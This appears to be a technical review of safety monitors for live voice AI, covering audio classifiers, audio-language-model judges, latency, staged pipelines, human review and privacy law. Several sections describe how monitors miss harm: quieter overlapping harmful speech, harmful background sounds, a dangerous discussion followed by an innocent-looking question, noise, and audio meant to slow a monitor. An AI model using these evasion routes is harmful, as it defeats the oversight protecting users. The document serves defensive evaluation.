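OpenAI has published no such figures for GPT-Live, its current voice model. OpenAI's July 2026 card says testers found the new models followed its policies on voice cloning and impersonation even without system-level safeguards. Strange output may still occur in other products. In October 2026, the title of a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum claimed that GPT-Realtime-2 was speaking nonsense that did not appear in the logged transcript. Nobody has verified the report, but a monitor that read only the logged transcript would miss such a fault.

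Small classifiers can also check the user's speech. Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, describe one built on the encoder of a small version of Whisper. The encoder turns 30 seconds of audio into 1,500 vectors e₁ to e_T, and VoiceShield averages them:

h = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) / T

A small network then turns h into a probability that the request is malicious. Ranjan and colleagues trained this network, which has about 130,000 parameters, and left Whisper unchanged. The decision takes 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics processor. Whisper's decoder can produce a transcript at the same time, but the decision does not use it.

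Averaging makes the classifier fast, but it can dilute short sounds. A word that lasts a fifth of a second covers about ten of the 1,500 vectors. Ranjan and colleagues see this as an advantage, because they expect malicious intent to run through a whole utterance and want the classifier to ignore brief disturbances. Averaging is better suited to catching a long attempt to talk an agent out of its rules than a request that depends on one word. The encoder reduces the dilution by mixing information about each word into the surrounding vectors.

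VoiceShield may also use little of the sound beyond the words. Its training and test data are 6,310 clips that voice actors recorded in studios. In typical malicious clips, the speaker asks for a user's credit card number or the system's hidden instructions, and these requests are recognizable from the words alone. Ranjan and colleagues argue that transcripts lose whispering and stress in the voice, but they don't test a transcript monitor on the same clips, so their results can't show whether VoiceShield benefits from such cues. It may rely mostly on the words, as a transcript monitor does, but skipping transcription would still save time and avoid some transcription errors.

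Small sound classifiers also need labelled recordings, which are scarce. *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment* (2024), on moderating voice chat in games and chat rooms, describes the lack of real recordings as a severe limit. To compensate, it used a text model during training to teach the classifier more about meaning, and the finished classifier needed only the audio.

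### Asking a large model to judge

Unlike a small classifier, which can perform only the check it was built for, an audio-language model can check a recording against a written policy. Developers can change the policy by editing the instructions, and the model can explain its decision. *OmniGuard* (2025), for example, returns a verdict, the categories of violation and a written explanation. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) uses one model to judge text, images, video and audio.

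A model can receive a sound and still fail to take it into account. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, created recordings in which the harm was easy to overlook. In some, a harmful sentence partly overlapped a harmless one and was quieter and faster. In others, harmless speech played over violent or sexual sounds. The researchers asked the model whether each recording was suitable for a listener such as a five-year-old, and counted a miss if it approved. In another set, two people discussed something dangerous, and the model was then given an innocent-looking written question, such as how to make "the device mentioned in the discussion". The researchers counted a miss in this set if the model gave a harmful answer.

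They also trained their own judge, SALMONN-Guard, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni on about 8,500 harmful and 1,800 harmless examples. The table shows how often each model missed the harm and how often it raised a false alarm on 400 harmless clips.

| Model | Overlapping speech (%) | Harmful background (%) | Discussion (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99.8 | 100.0 | 87.0 | 1.3 |
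| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 99.6 | 53.7 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3 | 88.6 | 63.9 | 1.0 |
| SALMONN-Guard | 12.9 | 5.2 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Omni approved every recording with a harmful background, while the version trained as a judge approved 5%. The two versions have the same design, so most of the improvement must come from training. The original model may have detected the sounds without treating them as relevant to safety. Gemini's misses also depended on how the harmful sentence sounded. On a sample of 100 overlapping clips, its miss rate rose from 42% to 61% when the researchers sped the sentence up from 1.1 to 1.5 times its normal speed.

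SALMONN-Guard had an advantage because it had trained on the same three kinds of recording, although with different requests. But it also did well on attacks it had not trained on, missing none of 246 recordings from one set in JALMBench and 3% of 1,800 edited recordings from another. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13% and 23%, respectively.

Yang and colleagues give SALMONN-Guard's overall miss rate as 20% in the abstract and 11.3% in the results table, but the category rates and clip counts in that table give 9.0%. The same calculation gives 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the reported 66.8%. SALMONN-Guard has a far lower miss rate than Gemini on any of these figures. The false-alarm result is weaker evidence, because zero in 400 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%, and the clips contained nothing harmful, which made them an easier test than a news report about a shooting would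 be.

### What audio judges add to a transcript

In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) tested whether judges rate the safety of spoken conversations better from the sound, a transcript or both. They started with 100 harmless synthetic conversations of three to ten turns. They made 24,000 harmful versions by having GPT-4o rewrite one turn in each, across eight categories of harm and five levels of severity, and having a speech synthesiser read the new turn in the original speaker's voice. Each judge scored conversations from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).

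They measured sensitivity by how far a judge's average score fell when a conversation became harmful, using the severity level with the smallest fall:

sensitivity = smallest value of (average for harmless conversations − average at one severity level)

If a judge gives harmless conversations 0.9 on average, and the level it handles worst 0.6, its sensitivity is 0.3. These are some of the results for judges with 7 to 10 billion parameters:

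| Judge | Input | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---:|
| Llama 3.1 | Perfect transcript | 0.457 |
| Llama 3.1 | Whisper Large transcript | 0.282 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Sound and perfect transcript | 0.280 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Sound and perfect transcript | 0.231 |
| MERaLiON | Sound only | 0.229 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Sound only | 0.154 |

The text-only judge did best with a perfect transcript, but a live system has to use a speech recogniser. With Whisper's transcripts, Llama's sensitivity fell by more than a third, even though only about 2% of the words in the harmful turns were wrong. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that the errors fell on the words that mattered. This may not be the whole explanation, because Llama's sensitivity was slightly higher, at 0.288, with transcripts from a smaller version of Whisper that made nearly three times as many errors. The transcripts may also have made it unclear who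 said what.

Even with Whisper's transcripts, Llama was more sensitive than any of the three original audio judges using sound alone. But the test favours text, because GPT-4o made the conversations harmful mainly by changing the words. The test contains no screams or gunshots, so it shows little about how well audio judges would detect them.

Adding sound to a transcript had no consistent effect. It left Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity almost unchanged but made it better at ranking conversations by severity. Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested later, scored 0.080 with a perfect transcript alone and 0.066 when sound was added. MiniCPM-o-4.5 had negative sensitivity with sound alone, with a perfect transcript alone and with both, so for at least one severity level it rated harmful conversations as safer than the originals.

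The prompt mattered as much as the choice of model, and rewording it changed sensitivity by up to 0.4. The position of the harmful turn also strongly affected some judges. Moving that turn from first to last changed Llama's sensitivity by an average of 0.31, enough to hide a large part of its advantage. In the paper's expanded comparison, Audio Flamingo 3's sensitivity with both inputs is 0.048 instead of 0.280. A developer would have to test the exact combination of model, transcript and prompt that the product will use.

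An audio judge may also share weaknesses with the model it monitors. SALMONN-Guard is based on Qwen2.5-Omni, so audio designed to mislead that model might mislead the judge too. Feng and colleagues note that guard models in general remain vulnerable to sophisticated changes to the audio.

### AudioGuard's combined rules

AudioGuard, which Kang and colleagues introduced in April 2026, keeps the sound and the words separate until the final decision. One component, TextGuard, scores the transcript, and another, SoundGuard, scores the recording for certain voices and noises.

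SoundGuard is a speaker encoder with a small network on top. It can recognise more than 6,000 public figures, as well as children's voices and six groups of harmful sounds: gunfire or explosions, distress, sexual sounds, breaking or forced entry, struggles, and crashes. Each label gets its own score between 0 and 1, and several can be high at once.

Let s be the list of sound scores and c the list of content scores. A rule names some of each and sets a threshold τ for every score it names:

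the rule fires if every listed s ≥ its τ and every listed c ≥ its τ

Suppose someone asks a voice-cloning service to read "Send me $500 today and I'll send back double" in the voice of a well-known entrepreneur. The service blocks any clip that scores at least 0.7 for a public figure's voice and at least 0.5 for fraud. SoundGuard scores the voice at 0.82, and TextGuard scores the words at 0.64 for fraud. Both scores are above their thresholds, so AudioGuard blocks the clip. A moderator can see which scores triggered the block, and the company can change the thresholds without retraining either component.

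Each added condition can make a rule miss more cases, but it also makes false alarms much rarer. If the voice score were 0.66, this rule would not fire even with a fraud score of 0.99. If each of the two components recognised 90% of the cases it should, and their errors were independent, the rule would catch only 81%. Under the same assumption, if each component wrongly passed its threshold on 5% of harmless clips, both would do so on only 0.25%.

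A rule that requires both alarms therefore cannot catch a request that the transcript monitor has missed. With the monitors that catch 76% and 60% of harmful requests, it would lower recall to about 46%. To reach 90.4%, the developer needs separate rules, so that either score can trigger a block. AudioGuard allows this too. It checks rules in order of priority, and each rule can allow a clip, block it or send it for review. The voice-cloning service could add a rule that blocks any clip with a fraud score above 0.9, no matter whose voice it uses.

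SoundGuard's labels cover whose voice a clip resembles, but not whether the voice is synthetic. This doesn't matter for a service whose output is always synthetic. But on a phone call, SoundGuard could not distinguish a politician from a clone of the politician's voice. Accidental matches are also a risk because there are thousands of voices to compare. If an unknown speaker had a one in 100,000 chance of matching each of 6,000 public figures, and the chances were independent, about 6% of unknown speakers would match at least one. Requiring a content score as well makes such mistakes less serious.

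### How strong the evidence for AudioGuard is

Kang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.871 for AudioGuard, compared with 0.740 for Gemini 3 and 0.672 for GPT-Audio. A result counts as correct only if the system gets both the sound and the content right, or just the sound for clips without speech. AudioGuard took 1.42 seconds per clip, and Gemini 3 took 3.25.

Three of the seven test sets come from the team's own benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, which contains 13,535 English items. To build it, Kang and colleagues collected safety policies from more than 20 audio platforms, including Spotify, Zoom and Discord, and generated or gathered clips that broke them. They also included harmless clips that might cause false alarms, such as news reports and film scenes with sirens. A clip entered the benchmark only after three people agreed on its label.

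| Test set | AudioGuard (%) | Gemini 3 (%) | GPT-Audio (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AudioSafetyBench, speech | 83.2 | 35.7 | 28.9 |
| AudioSafetyBench, other sounds | 87.6 | 74.9 | 72.0 |
| AudioSafetyBench, ElevenLabs | 89.0 | 73.2 | 40.0 |
| Nemotron-Audio | 91.3 | 90.0 | 89.4 |
| Jailbreak-AudioBench | 89.3 | 86.2 | 82.9 |
| Omni-SafetyBench | 74.3 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| AdvWave | 95.3 | 90.0 | 91.8 |

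AudioGuard outscores Gemini 3 by an average of 25 points on its own team's test sets and four points on the other four benchmarks. The smaller lead is a better guide to how AudioGuard might compare on someone else's recordings, but it is less informative about voices because the other benchmarks often don't identify the speaker.

The team kept only unsafe clips that transcript moderation had missed, which also puts systems that rely on words at a disadvantage. This is a sensible way to find gaps in existing monitoring, but it makes cases that depend on the sound look more common than they are in ordinary use.

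The largest gap is on speech, and it comes almost entirely from identifying voices. TextGuard and Gemini 3 scored about equally well on the content of these clips. Gemini's score for sound alone was 35.7%, the same as its combined score, so the voice label accounts for its poor result. SoundGuard had been trained to recognise public figures. Kang and colleagues gave the rival models one fixed prompt that asked for a celebrity's name, "Child" or "Unknown Speaker", and required an exact match.

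Some models may have been unwilling to name the speaker. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by voice, to protect their privacy, and it correctly refused 98% of the time in OpenAI's test. If GPT-Audio had similar training, the benchmark would have counted its refusals as errors. A fairer test would have models say only whether the voice belongs to a public figure, or would fine-tune the rival models for the task, as Yang and colleagues did with Qwen2.5-Omni. A single prompt is also a weak basis for ranking models, given how much wording affected the judges in Ivry and Watanabe's test.

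The results for sounds other than speech are hard to interpret too. The prompt that Kang and colleagues print has no line for reporting a gunshot or a scream. Their paper also gives two accuracy figures for Gemini 3 on these clips, 74.9% overall and 57.3% for sound alone, which should be the same because there are no words to judge. SoundGuard is ahead by either figure, but the size of its lead is unclear.

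For the speed comparison, the team ran AudioGuard on its own graphics processor but sent clips to Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio over the internet, so the times for those two models include network delay and any wait at the provider. The comparison may reflect what a customer would experience, but it does not show that AudioGuard needs less computation. Two open models, Gemma 3n (0.82 seconds) and Audio Flamingo 3 (1.04 seconds), were faster than AudioGuard but were right only about half the time.

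AudioGuard's design is still promising, because a specialised voice detector is a reasonable way to enforce rules about voices. But there is only weak evidence that AudioGuard is much better than a large model at judging safety in general.

### When the same noise defeats both monitors

Adding a sound monitor to the transcript monitor with 76% recall helps only if it catches requests from the 24 in every 100 that the transcript monitor misses. If q is the share of those 24 that it catches, then:

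combined recall = 0.76 + 0.24 × q

If the misses are independent, q is 60%, the sound monitor's overall recall. But noise garbles the transcripts of 20 of the 24 requests, and it may also make those requests harder for the sound monitor to catch. In the table, the sound monitor always catches 60 of the 100 harmful requests, but the number it catches among the 20 noisy ones varies.

| Noisy requests caught (%) | Clear requests caught (%) | Combined recall (%) |
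|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 | 60 | 90.4 |
| 30 | 67.5 | 84.7 |
| 0 | 75 | 79.0 |

In the last row, a sound monitor that catches most harmful requests on its own adds only three points. It can also add false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 requests are harmful and each monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Even if the monitors' misses were independent, the sound monitor would catch only about three more harmful requests and add roughly 100 false alarms.

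There is some evidence that noise affects sound monitors. VoiceShield missed seven of the 300 malicious clips in its test, and Ranjan and colleagues found that four of the seven had significant background noise, such as restaurant noise. Seven misses are too few to estimate a rate, and the paper doesn't report how many noisy clips VoiceShield classified correctly. VoiceShield uses an encoder from Whisper, so it may have trouble with much of the same speech as a transcript monitor that uses Whisper.

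AudioGuard also lost some accuracy in noise. When Kang and colleagues mixed background noise into the speech clips at random points, its accuracy fell from 83.2% to 79.3%. Gemini 3's accuracy was much lower and barely changed, falling from 35.7% to 35.5%. The paper doesn't report how loud the noise was or how often one component caught a clip that the other missed.

A sound monitor's mistakes are more likely to be independent of the transcript monitor's if it checks something other than the request's wording. For example, noise that covers one word still leaves several seconds of speech for recognising a voice. But a voice detector would not catch someone asking how to get into an ex's bank account, because nothing about the voice makes the request harmful. To catch requests like that, the sound monitor has to work out what the speaker said, and the noise that hid a word from the recogniser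 may hide it again. A developer can measure q by running both monitors on the same noisy recordings and counting how many of the transcript monitor's misses the sound monitor catches.

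## Running monitors during a live conversation

The estimates for combined monitors assumed that each monitor received a finished recording. In a live conversation, a monitor may have to decide before the speaker has finished the request. It also has to decide quickly, because a caller who hears nothing for two seconds may think the line has dropped.

### Checking speech as it arrives

A sound monitor needs a stretch of audio to work on, so a live system cuts the stream into pieces called windows. If the windows sit end to end, a cut can fall in the middle of a phrase. One window might contain "how do I get into my" and the next "ex's bank account", and neither looks harmful alone. Overlapping windows reduce this risk. If the monitor checks a window of fixed length and then moves forward by a smaller step, then:

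longest phrase certain to fit in one window = window length − step

If the monitor uses two-second windows that start every half second, any phrase of up to 1.5 seconds fits inside at least one window. That is roughly four words, enough for "my ex's bank account". However, the overlap means that the monitor processes every second of sound four times. The result for a phrase can also arrive as much as half a second after the phrase ends, plus the time the check takes.

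Frequent checks also give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. A ten-minute call contains about 1,200 of these windows. If each harmless window had an independent 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, about 70% of harmless calls would have at least one. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring windows share most of their sound. A developer can lower it further by acting only when two windows in a row raise an alarm, although the monitor might then miss a very short sound.

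Short windows also lose the context needed to tell whether an answer such as "Yes, two of those would be enough" is harmless or dangerous. A live system therefore needs to keep a transcript of both sides as well, so that a text classifier can reread the conversation at the end of each turn.

Running transcripts change as the speaker goes on. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-Whisper, released in May 2026, writes text while a person is still talking. A recogniser that works this way has to guess at the latest words and may correct them once it has more sound. If a caller asks "how do I get into my Lexus", it might first write "my ex's" and then correct this when the caller adds "I've locked the keys inside". A monitor that ended the call at the first version would cut off someone locked out of a car. Even a correct partial transcript can mislead, because "how do I kill" might be the start of a question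 about a frozen computer program.

A common approach is to treat a word as settled only when it stays the same in two successive versions of the transcript. The system can act on unsettled words when the step is easy to reverse, such as delaying the reply, and wait for settled words before it refuses or hangs up.

Live transcription can also be less accurate than transcription of a whole recording, as it was for Scottish speakers in the NatWest test. A developer who tests a transcript monitor on whole recordings may therefore overestimate how well it will work on live calls.

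### Holding the reply or cutting it off

A system can hold its reply until the monitor has finished, or start speaking and stop if the monitor raises an alarm. LiteLLM's transcript check takes the first approach by turning off automatic replies until the check has run. OpenAI took the second with GPT-4o's voice classifier, which could stop a reply partway.

With the second approach, the user hears part of the reply before it stops. At a normal pace of about 2.5 words a second:

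words heard ≈ 2.5 × (speech the monitor needs + time to check it − playback delay)

If a monitor needs one second of the model's speech and takes 0.3 seconds to check it, a user who hears the speech immediately will hear about three words before the check finishes. Delaying playback by 1.3 seconds would prevent that, but it would also delay every harmless reply. The delay can be shorter if the model generates speech faster than the loudspeaker plays it, because the monitor can then check words before they are played.

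Whether three words matter depends on the type of harm. Three words of abuse, or three words in a copy of the user's own voice, may already have caused harm, while the first three words of instructions for making a weapon are useless.

Actions are different from speech because the system often cannot undo them. If a voice agent transfers money and the monitor raises an alarm half a second later, stopping the speech does not reverse the transfer. It makes sense to let the agent start talking immediately but withhold any payment, booking or deletion until the checks have finished.

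Developers can also gain time for a slower monitor by having the model say a short phrase before its main answer. GPT-Realtime-2 can open with "let me check that", for example. OpenAI presents these openings as a way to show users that the agent is working on the request, but they also take about a second to say, and the monitor could run during that second without adding silence. The phrase has to be neutral, since "sure, I can do that" would be an awkward start to a refusal.

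### The time budget

In 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o could respond to audio in as little as 232 milliseconds and took 320 milliseconds on average, similar to a person's response time in conversation. A monitor has to fit within roughly that time to go unnoticed.

Outside measurements suggest that customers waited considerably longer. Amazon's 2025 technical report on its voice model, Nova Sonic, includes figures from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models. In March 2025, GPT-4o took 1.18 seconds on average to produce its first sound through OpenAI's Realtime API, the service developers use to build voice products, and one reply in ten took more than 1.68 seconds. By November 2025, according to Amazon's report on its Nova 2 models, the median was 0.63 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Flash Live, 0.98 for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and 1.39 for Nova 2 Sonic.

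These measurements run from the end of the user's speech to the first sound of the reply, so they include the time to detect that the user has finished. OpenAI does not explain in its card how it measured the 320 milliseconds, so part of the gap may come from a different starting point or from network delay.

Published figures for individual components give a rough idea of what fits:

| Component | Delay (milliseconds) | Reported by |
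|---|---:|---|
| Detecting the end of a turn (median, strongest system) | 368 | *TurnBench* |
| Small sound classifier (VoiceShield) | 90–120 | Ranjan and colleagues |
| First sound of the reply (Qwen3-Omni, in theory) | 234 | Qwen Team |
| Combined sound and transcript monitor (AudioGuard) | 1,423 | Kang and colleagues |
| Large model as judge (GPT-Audio) | 2,542 | Kang and colleagues |
| Large model as judge (Gemini 3) | 3,245 | Kang and colleagues |

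If the steps run one after another, the delays add up:

total delay = turn detection + monitor + model

With VoiceShield at its slowest, the total is 368 + 120 + 234 = 722 milliseconds, more than twice OpenAI's average of 320 milliseconds. With AudioGuard, the total is 2,025 milliseconds. Even without turn detection, VoiceShield and the model take 354 milliseconds, slightly more than OpenAI's average.

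The steps can overlap, however. The monitor can start as soon as the speech stops, while the system is still working out whether the turn has ended and the model is preparing its first words. The reply then waits only for whichever takes longer:

total delay = the larger of (turn detection + model) and (monitor)

Turn detection and the model together take 602 milliseconds. VoiceShield finishes well before that, so it adds no delay. AudioGuard adds 821 milliseconds, and Gemini 3 as a judge would add more than 2.6 seconds. On these figures, a small classifier can check every turn without slowing the conversation, while a large judge would slow it.

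These are rough estimates because the figures come from different machines and tests. The times for GPT-Audio and Gemini 3 include sending the clip over the internet. AudioGuard's 1,423 milliseconds is the time to process a whole clip. A live version could transcribe most of a request before the speaker finished, leaving less to do afterward, but Kang and colleagues did not test one. They note that AudioGuard's sound and transcript checks can run at the same time, and that a developer can switch off components the product does not need.

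A developer also has to decide what the agent does when the monitor's verdict is late. If the monitor misses its deadline on 5% of turns, and the delays are independent, a 20-turn call has a 64% chance of at least one late verdict. Many calls would stutter if the agent always waited for the verdict, but always continuing without it would give an attacker a reason to send audio that slows the monitor down. The choice can depend on the stakes, so that the agent keeps talking about opening hours but waits before it resets a password.

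### From a signal check to an action

Since a slow monitor can't check everything in time, a practical system runs its checks in stages. The pipeline described here is one reasonable design, and its thresholds and error rates are illustrative.

The first stage estimates signal quality by checking for a low signal-to-noise ratio, clipped peaks, gaps from lost packets and overlapping voices. These problems aren't evidence of a harmful request, but they make the later results less reliable. If a text classifier gives a clear recording a low risk score, the request is probably harmless, but the same score is much weaker evidence when a burst of noise covers the main verb.

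On every turn, the second stage runs monitors that need little compute, such as a small sound classifier and a text classifier that reads the running transcript. Each monitor has two thresholds. The system lets a request through if its score is below the lower threshold and acts immediately if the score is above the upper one. Requests that score in between go to the third stage, where a slower monitor examines the sound, the transcript and the earlier conversation together.

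Suppose 20 of 10,000 turns are harmful. The cheap monitors pass on 19 of them, along with 300 harmless turns, so 319 turns (about 3.2%) reach the slow stage. If the cheap check takes 120 milliseconds and the slow one 1,423:

average checking time = 120 + 0.032 × 1,423 ≈ 165 milliseconds

Checking every turn with the slow monitor would take more than eight times as long on average. The callers behind those 300 harmless turns still wait about a second and a half, and if most of them have unusual voices or noisy homes, the same callers will be delayed repeatedly. The slow monitor also never checks the harmful turn that the faster monitors let through, so it can't catch that turn however accurate it is.

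The last stage is an action, and a spoken conversation offers more possibilities than allowing or blocking a clip.

- **Ask the user to repeat or clarify.** This suits a poor signal or an unclear word that would change the answer.
- **Refuse.** The system declines one request and carries on with the call.
- **End the session.** This is reasonable when a user keeps trying to get round refusals, or when the system itself has malfunctioned, as when GPT-4o began to speak in the wrong voice.
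- **Send the case to a person.** A call centre can transfer the caller straight away. Elsewhere, a reviewer will usually hear the recording only after the call.

Suppose the caller who wants to get into an ex's bank account is now on a noisy bus. The transcript reads "how do I get into my bank account", and the text classifier gives it a fraud score of only 0.1. Because the signal check found a loud noise just before "bank" and the agent can reset passwords, the system doesn't trust the low score and asks, "Whose account do you need to get into?" If the caller answers "my ex's", the agent refuses. If the caller says "mine", the agent continues with the usual identity checks, because the caller could be lying.

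A question about an uncertain word takes an honest caller a few seconds to answer. Asking one after every noisy turn would make the service frustrating to use on a bus, so it is better to ask only when the word affects something important. Ending the session is also risky. If a caller in distress says something that resembles a threat, hanging up could leave them without help, so transferring them to a human is much safer.

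### Logging, human review and retraining

After a call, the developer must be able to find out why the system acted as it did. A useful log contains the monitors' scores and thresholds, the time of every verdict, the version of each component, the signal quality, the device type, the action taken and the part of the reply that the user heard. Without the verdict times, the developer couldn't distinguish a monitor that flagged a harmful request two seconds too late from one that flagged it in time.

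Reviewers have to check some unflagged turns as well as the calls that raised an alarm, because the flagged calls show how many alarms were right but not which harmful requests the monitors missed. Harmful requests are rare, so a purely random sample would contain very few. It is more efficient to review a larger share of the turns where mistakes are likely, such as those with poor signal quality, scores just below a threshold or a user who had to repeat a request.

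The developer then has to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose a service handles 100,000 unflagged turns, of which 10,000 are noisy. Reviewers check 1,000 of the noisy turns and find six missed requests, then check 900 of the 90,000 clear turns and find one. Each noisy miss stands for ten turns and each clear miss for 100:

estimated misses = 6 × 10 + 1 × 100 = 160

Pooling the two samples would give 7 misses in 1,900 turns, or about 368 in 100,000, more than twice the estimated 160. But 100 of those 160 come from a single clear recording, so the developer would need to review more clear turns before relying on the total.

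Reviewers need to listen to the recording as well as read the transcript, since the transcript may contain the error that caused the monitor's mistake. They should also judge the recording before they see the monitor's verdict, so that it doesn't influence them. When two reviewers disagree, the written policy may be unclear, and retraining the monitor on either answer would teach it something arbitrary.

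The corrected examples can go into the next round of training, but the developer has to set some aside for testing. Training only on flagged calls would reinforce the monitor's existing behaviour, because the training data would leave out the requests it missed. A new recogniser can also change the kinds of errors in the transcripts, so the developer has to retest the monitor after each recogniser update, even if the monitor itself hasn't changed.

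### Failures that an average hides

Amazon's report on Nova 2 illustrates why results need to be split up. Amazon measured the word error rates of three live voice models on recordings in seven languages (Common Voice), questions in regional varieties of English (SD-QA) and recordings of meetings (AMI), some made with distant microphones.

| Model | Seven languages (%) | Accented English (%) | Meetings (%) |
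|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nova 2 Sonic | 6.5 | 4.6 | 29.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Live | 15.9 | 30.2 | 63.8 |
| GPT-Realtime | 8.4 | 4.3 | 35.9 |

Nova 2 Sonic's simple average error rate is 13.6%, about twice its rate on the first test and less than half its rate in meetings. A monitor that relies on its transcripts might therefore be adequate for speech from a headset but poor for speech from a conference phone.

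Amazon found that Gemini sometimes transcribed accented English in the wrong language, such as Hindi for Indian English, so its 30.2% average may not mean that it struggled with accents generally. A text classifier trained only on English examples would then receive Hindi text from a person who had been speaking English. Telling the recogniser which language to expect might be enough to fix this. Amazon ran this comparison against its competitors' products, so an independent test would be better evidence for the ranking.

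Sometimes one split isn't enough. Here are invented results for a monitor tested on 1,000 harmful requests:

| Condition | Harmful requests | Caught | Recall (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quiet, headset | 500 | 480 | 96 |
| Quiet, speakerphone | 300 | 279 | 93 |
| Noisy, headset | 120 | 102 | 85 |
| Noisy, speakerphone | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 901 | 90 |

The monitor's overall recall is 90%, but it misses half of the requests made on a speakerphone in a noisy place. Recall is 71% across all noisy places and 84% across all speakerphones, so the full extent of the problem shows only when the results are split by both noise and device.

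An update could also make that problem worse without changing average recall. If recall on noisy speakerphones fell from 50% to 30%, and recall on quiet headsets rose from 96% to 99.2%, the monitor would still catch 901 requests.

Measuring recall separately for each combination of language, noise level and device takes a lot of data. With 80 harmful requests, a measured recall of 50% could easily be 11 points too high or too low. Seventeen languages, two noise levels and two devices make 68 combinations, which would take 5,440 harmful test requests at 80 each. A developer could start with the combinations that are common among users or looked weak in earlier tests.

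### What companies say they run

OpenAI's May 2026 announcement of GPT-Realtime-2 describes "active classifiers" that run over Realtime API sessions and can halt conversations that break the company's rules on harmful content. Developers can add their own checks with OpenAI's Agents SDK. The announcement does not specify whether the classifiers analyze transcripts or audio, how quickly they act or how often they are wrong. It says the safeguards are meant to prevent misuse, and its safety section does not mention noise, accents or adversarial audio.

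OpenAI had been more open about its methods in 2024, when the GPT-4o system card described what each monitor checked. The card listed noise, echoes and interruptions as threats to safety behaviour, but it did not link any of the monitors to these threats.

OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-Live describes checks on inputs and outputs during the conversation. OpenAI added support for telephone calls when it opened GPT-Live-1 to developers in September. Because phone lines remove part of the speech signal, results by device matter more for agents that work over the telephone than for an app that uses a phone's full microphone signal. GPT-Live-1.1 became available to developers on 20 November 2026, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI开放GPT-Live-1.1 API* (2026).

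Amazon's 2025 report on the first Nova Sonic comes closest to giving a reason for live moderation that could include altered sound. Amazon moderated both inputs and outputs to detect "unsafe, malicious, or alignment-evasive prompts". Alignment-evasive prompts could include adversarial audio, but the report does not mention it. Amazon also tested the model's performance by speakers' age, gender and accent, and checked whether its tone of voice was appropriate, but the report does not connect these tests to the live moderation.

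The later report on Nova 2 describes safety tests and attempts by outside experts to provoke harmful behaviour, but no live monitor for Nova 2 Sonic. Amazon tested three other Nova 2 models as content moderators, using written material. The developer guide from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists robustness to background noise and accents among Nova 2 Sonic's features. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Nova 2*, a May 2026 update reduced unintended changes in the model's voice by 52% on an internal set of customer-service data. A voice classifier may therefore have fewer problems to catch, but a relative figure doesn't show how many remain.

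Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), the safety card for a live voice model released in March, lists human and automated evaluations and the content the model should not produce. It describes no live monitor and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for safeguards. Google's *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* promotes the model's ability to stay reliable by filtering out noise such as traffic and television. The March card may no longer reflect current practice, because Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a Gemini 3.8 Audio card, dated 24 September 2026, for newer live models.

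OpenAI's May 2026 announcement, Amazon's two reports and Google's March card do not name noise, accents or adversarial audio as a reason for monitoring live conversations. When Amazon and Google discuss noise, they present it as something the model handles well. The companies may do more than they publish, and they have good reason to keep some details from attackers. But customers can't learn from these documents whether a monitor still works on a bad phone line.

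### What it costs in privacy

Stored recordings make nearly every part of reviewing a voice monitor easier, but they can identify the person speaking. A speaker encoder produces a vector, often called a voiceprint, that can link a few seconds of speech to other recordings of the same person. Someone who obtains the recordings could also use them to clone the person's voice, which is harder to change than a stolen password. The audio may also reveal an illness, an accent or a child in the room.

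In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation treats a recording of an identifiable person as personal data. A company needs a legal basis to keep the recording, must tell people what it is for and how long it will be stored, and may not keep it longer than that purpose requires. The rules are stricter for voiceprints, because a company may not process biometric data to uniquely identify someone unless a specific exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. This stricter rule applies when a company processes a recording to identify the speaker, not merely because the recording contains a voice.

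The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their voices, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre monitor that detects distress in customers could break this rule if it also scored the employee's emotions.

OpenAI says its Realtime API fully supports keeping data in the EU for applications based there. This helps customers who need to control where their data is stored, but a company that stores recordings in Europe still needs a legal basis and a deletion date.

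Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, one of the strictest biometric laws in the United States, explicitly covers voiceprints. Before collecting one, a company has to tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release, which can be electronic. It also has to publish a retention policy and destroy the voiceprint once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

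The Illinois law does not define "voiceprint", so it can be unclear whether a monitor creates one. In 2022 a federal judge allowed a customer's claim over McDonald's drive-through voice assistant to proceed because the system's analysis of customers' voices plausibly amounted to collecting voiceprints. The judge did not decide whether it did. A developer has more reason to worry about this if their monitor contains a speaker encoder than if it only transcribes words.

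Other state laws govern ordinary recordings. California, for example, requires everyone on a confidential call to consent before anyone records it. Consent is particularly difficult for a device in a shared room, because a user who accepts the terms of service can't consent for a visitor whose voice the microphone also picks up.

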